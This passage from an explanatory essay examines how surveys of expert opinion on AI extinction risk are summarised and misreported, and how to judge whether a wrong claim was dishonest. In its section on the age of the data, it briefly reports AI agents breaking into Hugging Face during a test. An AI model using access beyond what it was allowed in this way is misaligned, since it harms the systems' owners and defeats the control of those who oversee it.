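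Experts disagree widely on the probability of extinction from AI, and a summary that says they agree is false. In the 2022 tournament, even the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from about one in a million, or less, to 37 per cent, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

These three short summaries are accurate:

- **"In December 2024, about half of the AI authors who answered a large survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more."** It has the people, the outcome, the date and the source. The words "who answered" avoid a guess about everyone else.
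- **"Many AI experts see at least a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad, but they disagree widely about how likely it is."** This is the best choice for a speaker with only one sentence, because each half stops a listener from misreading the other.
- **"In 2024, few AI researchers named extinction as their biggest worry, though many thought there was a real chance of it or something about as bad."** The first half rests on the UCL survey and the second on AI Impacts.

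These three are not:

- **"Experts agree that there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping us out."** Ten per cent was the median answer in one survey, and at least a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less. The question also covered disempowerment.
- **"Most experts think the risk is negligible."** The AI Impacts results contradict this unless non-response bias was very large. The best evidence for it is the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. But when people in the tournament had to divide an extra 10,000 dollars between threats to humanity, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. People don't usually do that with a risk they consider negligible.
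- **"Experts say there is a one-in-five chance that AI will kill millions of people by 2030."** This misreports the Delphi study, where the one in five includes outcomes in which nobody dies.

A sceptic may object that the second accurate summary still makes extinction sound like a mainstream fear. They can truthfully add that the median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below half a per cent. A concerned speaker can add that the tournament's median AI expert gave a figure about eight times as high. If there is room for only one of these figures, it's better to leave out both.

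### How old the data are

| Data | When people answered | Age in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Until 31 October 2022 | 4 years |
| UCL survey | Summer 2024 | Just over 2 years |
| Pew survey | August–October 2024 | About 2 years |
| AAAI survey | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | About 1½ to 2 years |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | 22 months |
| Delphi study | Late 2025 | About a year |
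| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 8 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute's current panel | 19 May–10 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybernews poll | 1–9 October 2026 | New |

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so the only figures for extinction alone come from people who had never used ChatGPT. All but the last of these surveys ended before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the national security survey, said she was sure that recent incidents of this kind would have influenced its results if they had happened before it closed.

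They might not push every estimate up. Some forecasters on the institute's panel expected early warning events to make governments act before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who thinks that way could see the Hugging Face attack as a warning that makes governments more likely to act.

The best way to find out whether experts have changed their minds is to ask the same people again. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* did this for AI's overall impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale measures how large AI's impact will be, not whether it will be harmful, so these results can't show whether fear of extinction also rose.

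Comparing surveys of different people is riskier. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel answered almost the same question with 5 per cent. The first group consisted of AI specialists, many of whom probably had links to effective altruism, while the second includes economists and think-tank staff, so the two figures don't show that experts' fears have more than halved since ChatGPT. The superforecasters' medians were 2.1 per cent in 2022 and 2.4 per cent in 2026, which gives no sign of a fall.

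## Deciding whether a wrong claim was dishonest

A reader who finds that a claim about expert opinion is wrong still has to decide whether to trust the speaker less. The speaker may have misremembered a number, relied on someone else's bad summary, or accepted a welcome figure without looking closely, or may have known that the claim was false. The reader may not be able to tell which of these happened.

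Six questions help to tell them apart. It's best to ask them in this order, because a trivial error may not be worth pursuing any further:

1. How large is the error?
2. Does it change the conclusion a listener would draw?
3. Did the speaker have the source?
4. Do the speaker's errors all favour one side?
5. Has anyone told the speaker about the error?
6. Did the speaker correct it?

What the speaker knew and how they responded when someone pointed out the mistake are better evidence of honesty than the error's size or effect. Size and effect show how much the error matters, but not why the speaker made it.

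### Large errors and important ones

TIME's *Max Tegmark*, an interview with the physicist, originally reported that 3,000 people had signed an open letter, when more than 30,000 had. The error was tenfold, but it's easy to drop a zero, and the mistake made the letter look less popular than it was. The interview also reported that the signers had asked for a pause in all AI development, when they had asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That mistake was probably worse, because it made their demand sound far more drastic. The magazine corrected both.

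An honest error can also invalidate a finding. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied predictions of when AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a mistake in how they built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and reported that both men agreed with her. Anyone who cited this result before then unknowingly misinformed people about experts.

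One can judge the effect of an error by correcting the words and asking whether a listener would now think something different. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Changing "half" to "nearly half" would hardly alter anyone's view. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* noted that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 per cent. Restoring the omitted phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" matters more, at least to a listener who cares whether the 10 per cent is a chance of everybody dying.

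### What the speaker had read

Tegmark made the claim twice in his article and linked to the survey results both times, so he could have checked the wording. But the links count slightly in his favour, since someone trying to deceive readers has little reason to send them to the evidence. The 2022 write-up was also terse, and Katja Grace, whose team wrote it, concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that this may have contributed to misunderstandings of how the survey worked.

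The evidence that Tristan Harris's organisation knew the full wording is stronger. On 24 March 2023, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) in *The New York Times*, attributed the 10 per cent figure to "half of those surveyed" and included the words about disempowerment in brackets. On the same day, the first takeaway on the page for Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *The AI Dilemma* (2023) was that half of AI *researchers* believed humans had that chance of going extinct.

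The essay also made a mistake, pairing the result for losing control of AI with the broader wording about future AI systems. But two of its three authors had founded the organisation, so the organisation can't easily claim it didn't know what AI Impacts had asked. The podcast page may still have an innocent explanation, such as a member of staff writing the takeaways from memory or cutting the phrase to keep the list short.

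If all of a speaker's errors favour their own side, that is good evidence of bias but much weaker evidence of lying. Suppose a speaker makes five errors and all five help their case. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt, this would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. But sincere people tend to check figures less carefully when the figures help their case. If each of an honest speaker's errors has an 80 per cent chance of helping, all five will help about a third of the time.

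A misreading repeated in several places should count as one error. Harris's podcast page, his recorded talk and his posts promoting it all relied on the same survey result, so similar wording in all three doesn't show that he made several separate errors.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's correction

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported the first forecasts from LEAP, its panel of AI experts. It incorrectly stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance that, by 2030, the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The error concerned the speed of progress rather than extinction, but it was still an error about what experts believe.

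Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, noted that the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The 23 per cent was therefore a forecast of how the panel would vote. In Bouchard's comparison, someone who expects Joe Biden to win 55 per cent of the vote may think he is 90 per cent likely to win the election, and you can't work out the second number from the first.

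Another forum user, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the institute had mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress? The main text of the report presented the answers this way.
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" more often than the other scenarios? A footnote described the question roughly like this.
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? This is what the institute had asked.

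A person's estimate of how likely something is to happen can differ from their estimate of how likely a panel is to conclude that it happened. In an example from titotal, a panelist thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She gives the panel a 90 per cent chance of choosing "rapid" if rapid progress happens, and a 20 per cent chance of choosing it if rapid progress doesn't happen. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 per cent. Reporting that figure as her estimate of rapid progress would overstate her estimate by 13 percentage points.

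One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard on the forum and agreed at once that the text should have included the words "best matching", since a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. At first the author defended presenting the answers as probabilities. The institute had asked about the panel's future vote because it can check a vote and so reward accurate forecasters. But by 2 December, less than three weeks after the first criticism, the institute had changed the report and the forum post announcing it to state that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose "rapid".

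Ezra Karger of the institute told titotal that the error had no large effect, because the report had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal called this a fair point but replied that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that the institute had cited this result twice when introducing the report. They may both be right, since an error that has little effect on a long report's findings can still matter a lot to a journalist who takes one number from it.

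The new wording doesn't make the 23 per cent fully reliable. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. The answers may therefore mix probabilities with predictions of a vote, and nobody can now separate them.

The episode is nonetheless evidence that the institute was honest. It printed the exact question in the report, which is how Bouchard caught the mistake. The error also didn't help the institute's argument, which used the 23 per cent to show that experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. If the experts' real estimates were lower, as titotal's example suggests, the mistake understated that contrast.

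The institute didn't accept every criticism. Bouchard also argued that even the "slow" scenario described a lot of progress, including household robots that can unload a dishwasher, and that such a high baseline could distort people's answers. The author defended the choice, replying that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Under Anderson's criterion of epistemic responsibility, experts should respond to objections, and rejecting an objection with reasons counts as responding to it.

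### Reactions to Tegmark's sentence

Some of the people who challenged Tegmark were sympathetic to him. On a forum where readers praised his article, one reader pointed out that the result applied only to the survey's respondents and called his claim "misleading as phrased". Another defended the survey's precautions against bias and proposed a bet that a higher response rate wouldn't change the results. A third noted how few people had answered the question about AI in general, and none of the three accused Tegmark of lying.

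Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the press, was much harsher. In her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, she called the claim false and asked *The New York Times* and *Time* to publish corrections.

Neither Tegmark's article nor the podcast page seems to have changed. In October 2026, Tegmark's claim was still in his article twice, with no correction notice. *Time* had modified the page that August, but the modification date doesn't show what changed. In March 2026, the Center for Humane Technology still listed its version first among the podcast's takeaways, three years after publishing it.

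This counts against both Tegmark and Harris, but not heavily, because leaving an old sentence online is less serious than repeating it to a new audience. It isn't clear that either of them read the criticism, and posting a comment on a forum isn't the same as telling them. Tegmark would also have needed the magazine's help to change his article, though the interview shows that its editors do correct mistakes of this kind. Harris's organisation controls its own website, so it could easily have fixed the sentence.

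"Half" would reasonably describe the people who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024, but that can't make a 2023 claim about the 2022 survey accurate.

On this evidence, it seems fair to call the claim careless but not dishonest. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt went much further and called it "disinformation", which usually means a deliberate falsehood, but she showed only that it was inaccurate. She also wrote that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey, but AI Impacts' next survey, which asked nearly the same questions, passed peer review. She had a reasonable case for a correction and weakened it by guessing at motives. Anderson counts false accusations of dishonesty against the person who makes them, so a reader should want evidence of intent before making one.

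### How much one error should count

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a speaker is dishonest about expert opinion. The speaker then gets a survey result wrong, making an error that 60 per cent of dishonest speakers and 40 per cent of honest ones would make at some point.

Out of 100 such speakers, 20 are dishonest, and 12 of those make the error. Of the 80 honest speakers, 32 make it too. So 12 of the 44 people who make the error, or 27 per cent, are dishonest. The error should make the reader only a little more suspicious.

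What the speaker does next can matter far more:

| What the speaker does | Dishonest speakers who do it | Honest speakers who do it | Chance of dishonesty, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the error | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Repeats it after a correction | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| Corrects it when told | 20% | 70% | 7% |

Repeating a corrected error is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest people rarely do it. In this example, most dishonest speakers don't do it either, but they are ten times as likely to as honest speakers. They are only one and a half times as likely to make the original error.

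The 71 per cent applies only if the correction reached the speaker and was right. Mathias Sundin's correction about a 4 per cent response rate, for example, was wrong. A speaker who read his article, checked the survey and kept quoting 17 per cent would be behaving well.

### Objections to using this marker

Someone who makes a wrong claim may be honestly repeating what they read. Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence in an article about his warning, and BroBible turned Harris's version into the headline *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, which left out the 10 per cent. Neither writer may have intended to deceive anyone. This is a good reason to ask whether the speaker had the source, to go easier on those who didn't, and for them to name the person they are repeating. "Tegmark writes that half of AI researchers think so" is true even if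 Tegmark is wrong. But someone who passes on figures without checking them is still an unreliable source, however sincere they are.

Every short summary simplifies, as a speaker might reply, but the accurate version is often just as short. "Half of respondents", the phrase Scientific American used for the next survey, is one word shorter than "half of AI researchers". The NBC presenter Lester Holt was also brief and accurate. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, he told viewers about a survey of AI researchers in which "nearly half said" there was at least a 10 per cent chance of the outcome. A fair test is whether a listener who later read the survey question would feel misled.

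The complaint that readers check opponents more closely than allies is harder to answer. The invented numbers show how much this can distort a verdict. Suppose two readers see the same speaker repeat an error after a correction. An ally who started with a 5 per cent suspicion of dishonesty should now be at 34 per cent, and an opponent who started at 50 per cent should be at 91 per cent. Although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, only the opponent will call the speaker a liar.

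An error is still an error when the person who found it checks one side more closely than the other. In a comment under titotal's post, Bouchard gave even the LEAP report's slow scenario less than a one in 1,000 chance of coming true by the end of 2030. Bouchard was therefore hardly a neutral reader, but the institute's wording was still wrong. Unequal checking does make tallies of errors worthless, though. If a sceptic's blog lists twenty mistakes by the concerned camp and two by sceptics, the difference may only reflect where the blogger looked. Before deciding what to call a mistake, it helps to imagine an ally making it. People can find fault with their own side, as the forum readers who challenged Tegmark did.

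Checking also takes time. Bouchard and titotal needed weeks to get one question corrected, and titotal didn't have time to examine the other 17 as closely. Most readers can't spend that long and don't need to. They can open a link and compare one sentence with one survey question in a few minutes, and stop there if the error is trivial. A reader without even that much time can treat the claim as unchecked, and neither repeat it nor accuse anybody. Speakers should do more of the checking, since one person who spends an hour on a figure can save thousands of listeners the trouble.

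### Being wrong about experts and right about AI

Whether a claim about expert opinion is accurate doesn't depend on whether the experts are right. Someone who claimed in 1950 that nearly all doctors accepted that smoking causes lung cancer would have misreported what doctors believed, even though smoking does cause lung cancer. Most geologists in the 1930s rejected the idea of drifting continents, so a report saying that would have been accurate, although the continents do drift.

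Even if Tegmark had exaggerated the survey on purpose, which nothing here suggests, AI could still be as dangerous as he thinks. He also argues that an AI much more capable than people could wipe them out without hating them, much as people drove the West African black rhino extinct because they had other uses for its habitat and horns. That argument doesn't depend on his statistic. A sceptic who quoted every survey accurately wouldn't have shown that AI is safe either, because the researchers who answered could be mistaken.

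A listener who loses trust in a speaker should be less sure of whatever else they accepted on that speaker's word, such as other statistics, accounts of private conversations, and assurances that the evidence on the other side is weak. An argument the listener can examine for themselves loses much less credibility. Correcting a false report of expert opinion may also change how likely the listener thinks extinction is, because expert opinion is still evidence about AI. Someone who believed that nearly all researchers expected a catastrophe should become less confident on learning that researchers are divided, but shouldn't conclude that the risk is zero.

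### Different standards for different speakers

People who run a survey have the questionnaire and the raw answers, so they have the least excuse for misdescribing either. They should publish the exact question and correct any errors in their own reports. A scientist who quotes someone else's survey can be expected to read the question first, but not to reanalyse the data.

Advocates usually prepare their material in advance and reuse it many times. The Center for Humane Technology presented its slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. It's reasonable to expect someone to check a figure that prominent against the survey, and to fix both the slide and the website if it doesn't match.

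Journalists often have only a few hours to write a story, so one badly worded sentence is weak evidence of dishonesty. They should still open any linked source, attribute the claim to whoever made it, and correct the story when a reader shows that it's wrong. Editors who publish outside contributors also have some responsibility for corrections, because a contributor can't add a correction notice alone.

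It matters whether company leaders are reporting their own opinion or somebody else's. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 per cent. That is his own estimate, so no survey could show that he misreported it. But when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he was also making a claim about his colleagues.

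Only the people who run an AI company can check claims about what its researchers think, and they have a lot of money at stake. Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to 2 trillion dollars. A chief executive who says the company's researchers are terrified, or that none of them is worried, could commission an anonymous poll of staff and publish the results. Until they do, they deserve less benefit of the doubt than a reporter who copied the wrong sentence from *Time*.
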